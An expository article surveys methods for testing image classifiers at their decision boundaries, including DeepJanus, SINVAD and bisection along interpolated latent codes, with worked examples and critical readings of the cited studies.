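# Testing image classifiers at their decision boundaries by latent interpolation and style mixing

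## Classifiers, decision boundaries and generated test images

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. A test set is finite and may miss situations that arise in use, so software-testing researchers have written programs that generate more test images. Many of these programs perform misclassification search, which means they look for any images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary testing looks more narrowly for images at which the classifier's output changes from one class to another.

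### From an image to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for the object dataset ImageNet, has 150,528. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

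pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the score of class i and K is the number of classes. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, call these probabilities a surrogate for confidence. The caution is justified because the formula does not ensure that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

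A classifier with only three classes, the digits 5, 6 and 9, might give a clearly written 5 the scores 3, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Redrawing the lower curve of the digit so that it begins to close into a loop might change the scores to 2, 2 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, a tie between 5 and 6. Closing the loop slightly further might change the scores to 1.9, 2.1 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06. The label changes from 5 to 6 even though this last step changes the probabilities by only a few hundredths.

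The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest probability. An image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 lies well inside the region of its leading class, because its tie is only for second place. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* that exact ties are unlikely in floating-point arithmetic. In practice, testers therefore settle for a boundary input, for which the two leading classes receive nearly equal probability. The threshold for "nearly equal" is a matter of convention. Weißl and colleagues also set a stricter ideal, in which the tied classes share all the probability, so 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would be perfect and 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 slightly off.

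Maryam and colleagues measure how close an image is to the boundary by subtracting the highest probability among the other classes from the probability of the expected class. The difference is positive when the classifier predicts the expected class, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For the three drawings above, it is 0.73, 0 and −0.09.

### Boundary value analysis and its limits

Testers of ordinary software focused on boundaries long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Boundary value analysis is based on the intuition that programmers make more mistakes where a program switches from one behaviour to another. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) describes the traditional procedure, in which a tester reads the specification, divides the possible inputs into partitions within which the program should behave alike, and picks test inputs at the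 borders between partitions.

*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) treats a boundary as a place where close inputs have distant outputs. It illustrates this with a much-copied snippet of code that converts a number of bytes into readable text. The code returns "999.9 MB" for 999,949,999 and "1.0 GB" for 999,950,000, one byte more. A tester who sees this pair can ask whether gigabytes should begin 50,000 bytes short of a billion. The paper scores such pairs by dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. With the difference in text length as the output distance, this pair scores 2, while 99,948 and 99,949, which both give "99.9 kB", score 0.

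It is less settled than textbooks suggest whether tests at boundaries find more faults than random tests. Dobslaw and colleagues report that an early comparison favoured random testing, that later studies contradicted it, and that the overall evidence is inconclusive.

The procedure does not transfer directly to images. For a function that adds two integers, Weißl and colleagues count five interesting values per integer (the two extremes, their immediate neighbours and one value in between), which gives 25 combinations. Five values for each pixel of an MNIST digit would give 5⁷⁸⁴ combinations, a 548-digit number. These would also be the wrong tests, because the extremes of a pixel's brightness are unrelated to the boundary of the class "5".

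The deeper obstacle is that testers have no specified partition of the inputs. Dobslaw and colleagues say that even for ordinary programs, no objective method exists for finding partitions. Someone can still write down when a byte counter should switch units, but nobody can write down in pixel values where the fives end and the sixes begin, which is much of the reason for training a network. A tester can therefore find where the classifier's boundary runs, but has no specification of where it should run and needs people to look at the images.

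Classifier boundaries are easier to find than those of ordinary programs in one respect, because softmax probabilities usually shift before the label does and a search can follow them. An ordinary program's output may stay constant right up to a boundary, which gives a search no hint of which direction to take. Dobslaw and colleagues compare the worst case to finding a needle in a haystack.

### Noise, altered pixels and new images

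Random pixels are easy to generate but nearly useless as tests. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) observe in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that most random images of MNIST size look like television static. Images that mean anything to a person fill only a minute part of the space of possible images. A classifier still labels the static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a square-root function, which can reject a negative number. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal. The developer learns little from this about how well it classifies animals, since no available answer would have been right.

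Another method that takes little computation starts from a real image and alters its pixels. DeepXplore, one of the generators in that study, changes the brightness or covers part of the picture, while DLFuzz adds noise that raises the chance of a wrong label. The results often remain recognisable, and human assessors accepted at least 96% of the DLFuzz images on each of three datasets. Riccio and Tonella object that such corruptions rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and that small changes keep the search close to the original images, leaving large parts of the input space untested. They consider these methods more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job on the inputs it exists to handle. Carefully chosen noise is still a sensible thing to test where an attacker may tamper with images.

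Weißl and colleagues make the same distinction between robustness and generalisation. A robustness test makes a small change to an existing image and checks that the label stays the same, while a generalisation test checks that the classifier correctly labels a new image that belongs to the task. Passing one does not imply passing the other. A digit classifier might keep the same label for every 7 in its test set when faint noise is added, and still mislabel a 7 with a crossbar if its training data had none.

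### Generative models and latent codes

Generative models supply the new images that generalisation tests need. Such a model learns from a collection of images how to turn a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The part that does this is called the decoder or generator, depending on the type of model. In experiments by Maryam and colleagues, a GAN produced ImageNet-style pictures from codes of only 128 numbers. Unlike a change to a single pixel, a small change to a code can alter shape, pose or colour across the whole image.

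Three types of model recur in the testing literature:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image, and it keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones; StyleGAN, a later variant, feeds a code separately to each layer of the generator.
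- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and so can produce a new image from noise.

How a test begins depends on the type of generator. With a VAE, Maryam and colleagues encoded a real test image whose label they already knew. With GANs and diffusion models, they drew a random code and specified a class through a label or a text prompt. The "true" class of the starting image is then the class requested, though the generator may not have produced an image of that class. Their procedure discards starting images that the classifier does not assign to the expected class, but this check relies on the classifier being tested.

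Generating test images in the latent space makes them more likely to be recognisable but does not guarantee it. When Kang and colleagues blended pairs of images, averaging the pixels gave unnatural mixtures, while averaging the VAE codes and decoding the result gave more natural intermediate images. They concede that a VAE learns from only a small sample of all realistic images, so it may represent the rest poorly.

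### Validity and label preservation

A generated image is an invalid test if it shows nothing that belongs to the task, or if it shows a different class from the image the tester started with.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's own list. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, because a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look absurd and still be clearly recognizable as a dog. Label preservation means that people still assign the image to its source class, the class from which the search started. Test generators need this property because they have no other source for the correct label. They start from an image with a known label, change it slightly, and keep the same label for the result.

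The assumption that a generated image keeps its original label can fail even when the image is valid. If a search turns a 5 into a well-formed 6 and the classifier labels it a 6, the testing program records a misclassification although the classifier is right. Generative models make this error more likely because changing the latent code can turn one well-formed digit into another without producing an unrecognisable image in between.

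To compare validity with label preservation, Riccio and Tonella generated 100 images per tool from the digit 5 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and showed each image to two crowd workers. For SINVAD, a tool that searches the latent space of a VAE, the two workers agreed about validity on 74 of the 100 images. They judged 90% of those valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5, so at most about six of the original 100 were confirmed failures of the classifier. On ImageNet, the gap between validity and label preservation largely closed for some tools but stayed wide in other experiments. With a GAN and the larger of two mutation sizes, Maryam and colleagues found that 84% of misclassified "teddy bear" images were valid and that 32% of those still showed a teddy bear.

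Both studies dropped images when the two assessors disagreed about their validity. This is reasonable when searching for misclassifications but less suited to boundary testing, because people may disagree about images that lie between two classes. If a classifier gives 5 and 6 nearly equal scores, that is defensible when people also hesitate between the two, but it exposes a weakness when everyone sees a plain 5, even if the classifier still labels the image correctly.

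### Three meanings of a frontier input

Researchers use "frontier" and "boundary" for at least three different things. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), which introduced the tool DeepJanus, defines the frontier as pairs of similar inputs, where the system handles one input correctly and the other wrongly. Weißl and colleagues mean a single input with near-equal confidence in two or more classes. The third usage is based on a change of label. The search used by Kang and colleagues rejects every image whose label has not changed and, among the rest, prefers the one whose latent code is closest to that of the starting image. Along a path of images, the corresponding point is the first image with a new label.

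These can differ. Suppose a generator produces five images on a path from a 5 to a 6, and people see a 5 in all but the last.

| Position on path | p(5) | p(6) | p(9) | Classifier's label | People see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 6 | 6 |

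The label first changes at 0.4, where the two leading probabilities, 0.62 and 0.30, are far from equal. They are nearly equal only at 0.6, where the label is correct. The images at 0.2 and 0.4 form a frontier pair if they are similar enough, because the classifier labels one correctly and the other incorrectly. The label also changes between 0.6 and 0.8, but those images are not a frontier pair because both labels are correct.

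Finer steps would remove part of the disagreement. If the probabilities vary continuously along the path, there must be a tie between 5 and 9 between 0.2 and 0.4, unless 6 briefly becomes the most probable class there, in which case the first tie is with 6. Smaller steps bring the first label change as close to a tie as the tester likes, but it would still not be at the tie between 5 and 6 that appears just after 0.6. To find that tie, a tester has to name 6 as the target class and search for its border with the source class, which is called targeted boundary testing. Changing the step size also can't show whether a crossing is a mistake, because that depends on the last column of the table, which only people can fill in.

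## The first searches for frontier inputs: DeepJanus and SINVAD

In 2020, two tools let testers search the area around a label change. They differ mainly in how they represent an image. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella built to find frontier pairs, represents a digit as a set of curves and moves the points that define them. SINVAD, by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, searches among the latent codes of a VAE. It first appeared in a workshop paper, and a longer journal version followed in 2024. Weißl and colleagues later used both tools as baselines for Mimicry, which mixes styles in a StyleGAN.

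Before DeepJanus and SINVAD, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) produced images at a classifier's boundary in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to change images of a source class slightly so that the classifier assigned them to a target class. A second autoencoder slightly changed the results to bring back the first label. This gave two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. The method then averaged their pixels, kept the half of the path that contained the label change, and repeated this until the probabilities of the two classes differed by less than a small threshold such as 0.0001. It fails if a midpoint lands in the region of a third class. Karimi and colleagues wanted to measure the shape of the boundary, for example how often the label flips on a straight line between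 two boundary images. The 2020 tools were instead meant to give developers test inputs.

### How DeepJanus finds frontier pairs

DeepJanus starts from MNIST images that the classifier labels correctly. The program Potrace converts each image to black and white, removes specks and fits a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that bend the line between them. To mutate a digit, DeepJanus shifts one randomly chosen point a little and converts the curves back into a 28 × 28 greyscale image. The strokes stay smooth, so the result still looks drawn with a pen.

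The search works on pairs of images. A pair begins as two copies of the same digit with one copy mutated, and each later mutation changes one of the two. Two scores decide which pairs survive:

f₁ = distance to the nearest archived pair − k × distance(a, b), where higher is better

f₂ = margin(a) × margin(b) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise, where lower is better

Here a and b are the two images, and the archive holds the best frontier pairs found so far. For digits, the distance is the Euclidean distance between the pixel values. The margin is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability among the other classes, so it is negative for a misclassified image. Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits, which gives distance from the archived pairs ten times the weight of closeness within the pair. They included the distance from archived pairs because the search covered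 only a tiny part of the frontier without it.

Minimising the second score, f₂, moves a pair towards the label change. Margins of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.40, while 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.08. If both images have crossed the boundary, with margins of −0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.06, and bringing one of them back would lower it. Once the margins have opposite signs, the score is always −1, so a pair with margins of 0.9 and −0.9 scores the same as a pair with 0.01 and −0.01. DeepJanus keeps the two images similar to each other but does not require either margin to be near zero, so it produces frontier pairs whose images are not necessarily boundary inputs.

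Since the two scores can conflict, DeepJanus uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. It ranks pairs highest when no other pair matches or beats them on both scores, and breaks ties in favor of those in less crowded regions. For digits, the search kept a population of 100 pairs over 4,000 generations.

DeepJanus adds a new frontier pair to its archive if the pair is far enough from every pair already there. If it is too close to one of them, DeepJanus keeps only the pair whose two images are more alike. It also replaces some of the worst pairs in the population with new ones generated from digits that have not yet led to an archived pair.

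### Judging a classifier by where it starts to fail

Riccio and Tonella take their motivation from ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on the safety of assisted and autonomous driving. The standard requires developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. With a neural network, developers cannot identify these situations by reading conditions in the code. Riccio and Tonella instead propose searching for the inputs at which the system starts to misbehave, then checking whether those inputs are plausible.

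Every digit classifier misreads some images, but a misreading is a defect only if people can still read the digit correctly. A classifier that first misreads a 5 when it has become illegible or looks like a 6 is not at fault. The frontier of a good classifier should therefore lie roughly where images stop being valid, while the frontier of a poor one should run among plainly valid images.

To test the argument, Riccio and Tonella trained the same network twice on the 60,000 MNIST training images. With the standard learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the network, it reached 99.11% accuracy on the test set. With a rate a thousand times smaller, it reached 84.34%. They ran DeepJanus on both versions for all ten digits and selected 90 misclassified images from each version's frontier, nine per digit. Twenty crowd workers each looked at nine of the 180 images,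 named the digit in each and rated their confidence on a scale from −2 to 2.

The second test used a simulated car that steers by the picture from an onboard camera. DeepJanus represents a road as a smooth curve through a series of control points and changes the road by moving these points. The margin is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre during the drive, so it is negative if the car leaves the lane. The poor version learned from a single wavy road, and the good version learned from that road and 30 varied ones. Riccio and Tonella used American road-design guidelines, rather than human judges, to decide which roads were valid. The guidelines recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour, so any road with a tighter bend counted as invalid.

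| | Good digit classifier | Poor digit classifier | Good driving system | Poor driving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier inputs judged | 90 | 90 | 142 | 229 |
| Counted as valid | 69 (77%) | 82 (91%) | 1 (0.7%) | 56 (24%) |
| Inner radius | 10.58 | 10.28 | 55.97 | 52.85 |
| Outer radius | 10.60 | 10.33 | 57.24 | 55.57 |

For digits, the difference in valid inputs is statistically significant and in the predicted direction. When workers named the right digit, they were also less confident about the good classifier's images, averaging 0.46 (between "borderline" and "quite confident") compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier's. Still, a person could read 69 of the 90 images that the good classifier got wrong, so most of its frontier lay among readable digits. That is further from the ideal than one might expect from the argument.

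The digit survey measured label preservation, which is slightly different from validity. Workers had to choose one of the ten digits and could not answer that an image showed none. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if the worker chose its source class, and only one worker judged each image.

The results for roads support the argument better. The good driving system left its lane on only one valid road, which met the guideline by 0.371 feet. The poor system failed on 56 valid roads, although three quarters of the roads on its frontier had bends too tight to be valid.

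In a further survey, two workers compared each pair of inputs, one from each frontier. For digits, both workers found the poor classifier's image easier to read in 77 pairs and the good classifier's image easier in 4, and they disagreed on 19. For roads, the counts were 79, 9 and 12. Riccio and Tonella report 95% and 89% agreement with their prediction, but these percentages exclude the pairs on which the workers disagreed. The counts also add up to 100 pairs per system, although the survey as described, with ten questionnaires of nine comparisons each, would have produced 90. Neither issue is large enough to reverse the result.

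The more serious limitation is that both experiments compare systems of very different quality. An ordinary test set already shows a fall in accuracy from 99% to 84%. The experiments don't show whether the frontier can distinguish two classifiers with the same accuracy, when a second measure would be most useful.

### The frontier radius and the comparison with DLFuzz

Human judgement is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also propose a number that a program can compute. The frontier radius is the average distance of the frontier inputs from one easy reference input Ω:

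radius(S) = sum of distance(x, Ω) over all inputs x in S, divided by the number of inputs in S

For digits, Ω is the same digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting, and for roads it is a straight road. The inner radius uses the inputs that the system handled correctly, and the outer radius uses those it got wrong. A larger radius should mean that the system tolerates larger departures from this easy case.

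In ten runs per system, each starting from a different sample of 5s or of roads, the good version had the larger average radius in every comparison. For digits, the difference was significant but small: the good classifier's outer radius was only 2.6% larger, although it made far fewer errors. For driving, the inner radius differed significantly (p = 0.018), but the outer radius did not (p = 0.093; the paper's usual threshold is 0.05). The paper's text nevertheless calls the difference in the driving system's radius significant without excluding the outer radius.

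Riccio and Tonella then gave the same 5s to DLFuzz, which adds noise to pixels. Its misclassified images had an average radius of 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one, a difference well within chance and in the wrong direction. The radius therefore distinguished the two classifiers when the images came from DeepJanus, but not when they came from DLFuzz.

They also conclude from DeepJanus's larger radii that it explores the frontier more thoroughly, but this conclusion is less certain. DLFuzz looks for small changes to an image, so its images stay closer to an ordinary digit, as expected. For the good classifier, switching from DLFuzz to DeepJanus raises the outer radius by 0.71, while replacing the poor classifier with the good one under DeepJanus raises it by only 0.27. The radius therefore depends on the search as well as the classifier. A developer could use it to compare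 two classifiers tested with the same search, but a radius of 10.6 means little by itself.

A later comparison is another reason to be cautious about how many of the possible failures DeepJanus finds. *DeepHyperion* (2021) introduced a tool that uses the same curve model of digits but searches by trying to fill a grid whose axes are visible features, such as stroke thickness and tilt. Over 30 runs of one hour each, the tool found failures in more cells of the grid than DeepJanus, and the cells lay further apart. The measure favours the newer tool, which was designed to fill this grid and does not have to stay near a label change. Even so, DeepJanus explicitly rewards variety and still missed many kinds of failing digit.

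### The need for a hand-made model

DeepJanus needs a hand-written model of the input. Curves can describe pen strokes and roads, but few objects in photographs can be described so simply. When Riccio and Tonella later compared five test generators, they found no effective model for ImageNet, so they left DeepJanus out of that part of the study.

The DeepJanus digit curves were reused for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the conversion turned colour photographs into black-and-white shapes. People judged 61% of the resulting images valid, and only 9% of the valid ones still showed the source digit. On MNIST, which the curve model suits, all the DeepJanus images were valid and 93% kept their label.

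That 93% is not directly comparable with the 77% for the good classifier in the 2020 survey, because the later study tested a different classifier, used only 5s and discarded images on which its two assessors disagreed.

### SINVAD's search over latent codes

SINVAD replaces the hand-made model with a VAE learned from the training images. The VAE for MNIST represents each digit as a code of 400 numbers. SINVAD encodes an image from the test set and creates a population of codes by adding random numbers to that image's code. It decodes each code into an image, runs the classifier on it and computes a score. It keeps the codes with the lowest scores and makes new ones by joining the first part of one code to the second part of another and adding a little noise. In the journal version, the search also resets some of the numbers to their original values, which concentrates the changes on the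 numbers that matter and speeds up the search considerably.

The score determines what the search looks for. Below, i₀ is the starting image and d(i) is the distance between the codes of image i and i₀.

| Goal | Score of an image i (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Any change of label | Infinite if the label is unchanged, otherwise d(i) |
| A change to target class t | Infinite if the label is not t, otherwise d(i) |
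| Disagreement between networks N and N′ | Infinite if N gives i the label that N′ gave i₀, otherwise m × d(i) |
| A chosen level of surprise s | Difference between the surprise of i and s |

Surprise measures how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on training images. When surprise is the goal, SINVAD changes one number of the code at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. For comparison, Kang and colleagues ran the same search directly on pixels. The pixel search reached a similar score with images that looked like static, while the search over codes produced recognisable digits. Both searches used the same classifier and goal, so the difference comes from the VAE.

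The score for a change of label contains no probabilities, but minimizing it still moves the search towards the boundary. While an image is beyond the boundary, SINVAD can lower the score by moving the image's code slightly back towards its starting point without restoring the old label. The best possible image is therefore the nearest one just across the boundary. Unlike DeepJanus, SINVAD has no term that spreads its results out, so their variety depends on the starting images.

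### Near ties and disagreeing networks

To check how close SINVAD's images came to the boundary, Kang and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes. On MNIST, the average gap was 0.064 for generated images, about the difference between 0.53 and 0.47, and 0.996 for ordinary test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.133 and 0.919. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, they were 0.042 and 0.195. The averages for generated images are based on 10,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only 200 for ImageNet-32, because decoding took much longer.

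These numbers show that the search works. They are a poor measure of classifier quality, because any classifier that gives different labels to two images from the same decoder must have a boundary somewhere among the images the decoder can produce. The test images are also an easy baseline, since nobody chose them for being near the boundary. On ImageNet-32, even ordinary photographs were often close to the classifier's decision boundary.

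The workshop paper had used a less direct check. Kang and colleagues switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its probabilities varied, assuming they would vary most near a boundary. The variation on MNIST was 0.746 for generated images and 0.137 for test images. The table also gives values of 0.785 and 0.020 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The description of the experiments mentions only MNIST and SVHN, so it is unclear which dataset the second pair of values belongs to.

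Only the workshop paper contains an experiment on two networks. Kang and colleagues searched for images of house numbers that their own nine-layer network and VGG-19, a larger standard network, would label differently. They show a few examples and suggest how a developer might use a larger collection. If many of the images had grey backgrounds, for instance, one of the networks might have trouble with such backgrounds. They describe these results as far from conclusive. The abstract of the 2024 article still lists boundary testing of two networks among its demonstrations, but the article itself contains no such experiment.

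The score for this search also has a gap, at least as printed. If c is the label that N′ gave the starting image, the multiplier is

m = 2 + (probability of c according to N) − (probability of c according to N′)

with both probabilities taken on the new image. It lies between 1 and 3 and is smallest when N has abandoned the label and N′ is still confident of it. But the condition for rejecting an image involves only the new label from N. If both networks switch to the same new label, the image still gets a finite score although the networks agree about it. The multiplier makes this outcome less attractive without ruling it out.

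### Confusable classes and mixed training labels

A 4 needs only a small change to look like a 9, but a 3 is hard to turn into a 4. Kang and colleagues used the search with a target class to find which pairs of digits a classifier was likely to confuse. They made 1,000 attempts for each combination of source and target class and measured the proportion in which SINVAD found an image with the target label, which they call the class escape rate.

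The escape rates roughly matched both how similar the digits look to people and the classifier's errors on the test set, but they differed more strongly from pair to pair. This is a practical advantage because a classifier that gets 99% of 10,000 test digits right makes only 100 errors, spread over 90 combinations of source and target class. Many combinations will have no errors or just one or two, too few to rank them.

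However, a high escape rate does not necessarily indicate a fault in the classifier. If the VAE gives 4s and 9s similar codes, a short search will often turn a 4 into a well-formed 9. Escape rates for a single classifier therefore depend on both the layout of the latent space and the classifier's behaviour.

The experiment with mixed labels separates the effects of the classifier and the VAE much better. Kang and colleagues mixed the training labels of two classes in a proportion α and trained a new classifier for each value of α. On MNIST they chose pairs that the search had rarely connected (0 and 1, 2 and 5, and 6 and 7). On ImageNet-32 the pairs included spiders with Siamese cats and airliners with dogs. They then subtracted the escape rate for a classifier trained on clean labels from the rate for each classifier trained on mixed labels. A VAE learns from images without labels, so the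 mixing should not affect it, and any increase in the escape rate should come from the classifier.

At low levels of mixing, up to α = 0.1, the escape rate correlated more strongly with α than the error on the standard test set did. The correlations were 0.877 for the escape rate and 0.525 for the test error on MNIST, and 0.829 and 0.454 on ImageNet-32. From α = 0.2 upwards, the difference was small. The escape rate had the slightly higher correlation on MNIST (0.977 and 0.952), and the test error had the slightly higher one on ImageNet-32 (0.930 and 0.911).

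The likely explanation is that a few wrong labels shift a classifier's probabilities before they change its answers. If one zero in twenty is labeled 1, the most probable label for a clear 0 is still 0, so the classifier still gets it right on the test set. But the boundary may have moved closer to the zeros, so SINVAD can cross it more often. If so, the experiment detects a change in the classifier that counting test errors would miss.

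It is not yet a working detector of bad labels. Kang and colleagues write that SINVAD identifies such problems more quickly than the test set, but they mean at smaller amounts of mixing, not in less computing time, since each escape rate requires many separate searches. They also knew which classes they had mixed and had a clean classifier for comparison. A developer who suspects bad labels usually has neither, and would need to know how often the escape rate rises for harmless reasons, which the article does not report.

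### Errors that come from the VAE

Some misclassifications arise before the search changes an image. Kang and colleagues tested a classifier for ten ImageNet-32 classes that correctly labelled 67.4% of the original test images. When they only encoded and decoded those images with a deep VAE designed for complex pictures, accuracy fell to 59.5%. With a simpler VAE, it fell to 32.6%. A tester who treated the decoded images as copies of the originals would blame the classifier for errors caused by details the VAE had lost.

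The loss can also change what an image shows. When Kang and colleagues encoded an unusual 7 with VAEs that had very short codes, the rebuilt digit was a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the VAE. A search that starts from such a code has the wrong source label. Even short codes worked for typical MNIST digits. Accuracy on rebuilt images stayed fairly stable with codes of at least ten numbers, until the code became longer than the image.

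If the VAE's training data contains few faces from some group, the VAE will rarely produce such faces. Kang and colleagues therefore warn that SINVAD may be a poor tool for finding unfair treatment of that group, even if the classifier's errors are concentrated there.

### What people saw in SINVAD's images

The largest study in the 2024 article covered 800 images and collected 18,000 evaluations of the generated ones from more than 500 people. Kang and colleagues started with 100 images from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters. For each, SINVAD produced an image near the classifier's boundary. Two standard pixel-altering attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini–Wagner attack, then produced one image each on the boundary between the same two classes, which made four images per start, including the original.

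Evaluators rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled the source class and how much it resembled the target class. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. An obvious 7 rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5.

The SINVAD image had the highest confusion score of the four for 55% of the MNIST starts and 58% of the EMNIST starts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Its advantage over FGSM, which came second, was clear but moderate. A randomly chosen SINVAD image was more likely to be the more confusing of the two than a randomly chosen FGSM image, by 26 percentage points on MNIST and 30 on EMNIST. People also took longest over the SINVAD images, at 7.20 seconds on MNIST compared with 6.90 for FGSM, but this effect was tiny and was not significant on EMNIST.

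An image of static would resemble neither class and would also get a high confusion score. To check that SINVAD's images were not like this, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings. An obvious 7 rated 5 and 1 totals 6, as does an ambiguous digit rated 3 and 3, while static should total no more than about 2. SINVAD's images averaged 6.12 on MNIST and 6.55 on EMNIST, close to the 6.24 and 6.44 of real images. They were mostly recognisable and looked like something between two characters.

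Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the VAE's latent space matches human perception, and the design supports that reading. All three methods targeted the same boundary of the same classifier, so the differences in confusion come from how each method changes an image. For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about the classifier. The attacks also found images on that boundary, and people more often saw these as plain examples of the source class. Such images reveal a clearer error or near-error than an ambiguous digit does, even if their noise would rarely occur in practice.

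This complicates the argument behind DeepJanus that a frontier of hard-to-read images is the sign of a good classifier. With SINVAD, such a frontier can also result from the VAE gradually changing one digit into another. The later comparison by Riccio and Tonella suggests how much the choice of tool matters. For the same MNIST classifier and source digit, 93% of DeepJanus's images kept their label but only 58% of SINVAD's did, although the two sets of images were equally valid.

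## Finding a boundary by interpolating between two latent codes

SINVAD starts from one latent code and tries many random changes to it. A tester who already has two codes whose images get different labels can use a much simpler search. The label has to change somewhere on any path between the codes, so the tester needs to vary only one number, the position on the path.

### Halving the path

The simplest path between two codes z₀ and z₁ is the straight line

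z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the first number of the code is 2 in z₀ and 4 in z₁, it is 2.5 at t = 0.25. Moving along this line is linear interpolation.

The tester first decodes both latent codes and checks that the classifier gives the decoded images different labels. Checking the original images is not enough because encoding and decoding an image can change its label, as Kang and colleagues found with SINVAD. The tester then searches the path between the codes by bisection (binary search), which Karimi and colleagues applied to pixels. At each step, the tester decodes the midpoint and keeps the half of the path whose ends still have different labels.

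The table below shows an invented path from a 5 to a 6. The classifier gives class 5 a probability of 0.97 at the start and class 6 a probability of 0.98 at the end.

| Step | t | p(5) | p(6) | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.5000 to 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 6 | 0.5000 to 0.7500 |
| 3 | 0.6250 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.5000 to 0.6250 |
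| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.5625 to 0.6250 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 5 | 0.5938 to 0.6250 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |

After six steps, the remaining interval is 1/64 of the path. The last image is nearly a tie, so it would count as a boundary input under most thresholds. People still have to judge whether the images at the two ends of the interval form a frontier pair.

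After n steps of bisection, 1/2ⁿ of the path is left to search. Ten steps leave 1/1,024, about a thousandth, and require twelve runs of the classifier, including the two for the ends. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead tests one point after another, in small steps, along lines between two images in pixel space. This is slower, taking up to about a thousand runs with steps of a thousandth, but it can reveal several label changes on the same path, whereas bisection finds only one.

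### What bisection guarantees

If the generator and the classifier are both continuous, as networks built from the usual layers are, a small enough change in the code changes the probabilities as little as one likes. The source class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 1. Because this difference changes continuously, it must be zero at some t in between, where the source class ties for the highest probability.

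Bisection keeps one end of the interval inside the source region and the other end outside it, so the interval always contains a point where the source class ties with another class for the highest score. This guarantees only that the path leaves the source region, not which class it enters, how often it crosses the boundary or whether people can recognise the images along the way.

The source class may tie with a third class instead of the target, such as the 9 on the earlier path from a 5 to a 6. A search that checks only whether the label is still 5 may then converge on the border between 5 and 9, while one that accepts only 5 and 6 has to stop without finding a boundary.

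Karimi and colleagues measured how often bisection succeeds under the stricter rule when applied directly to the pixels of randomly paired training images. For the digits 1 and 2, it reached a near tie in 79% of pairs with one MNIST network and 48% with another. For automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10, the figures were 12% and 14%.

When they started from pairs that their autoencoders had already moved close to the boundary, the success rates rose to 99% for both MNIST networks and to 71% and 74% for the CIFAR-10 networks. One likely reason is that a shorter path is less likely to pass through a third class. The rates might differ for paths between latent codes, but a tester still has to check for third classes.

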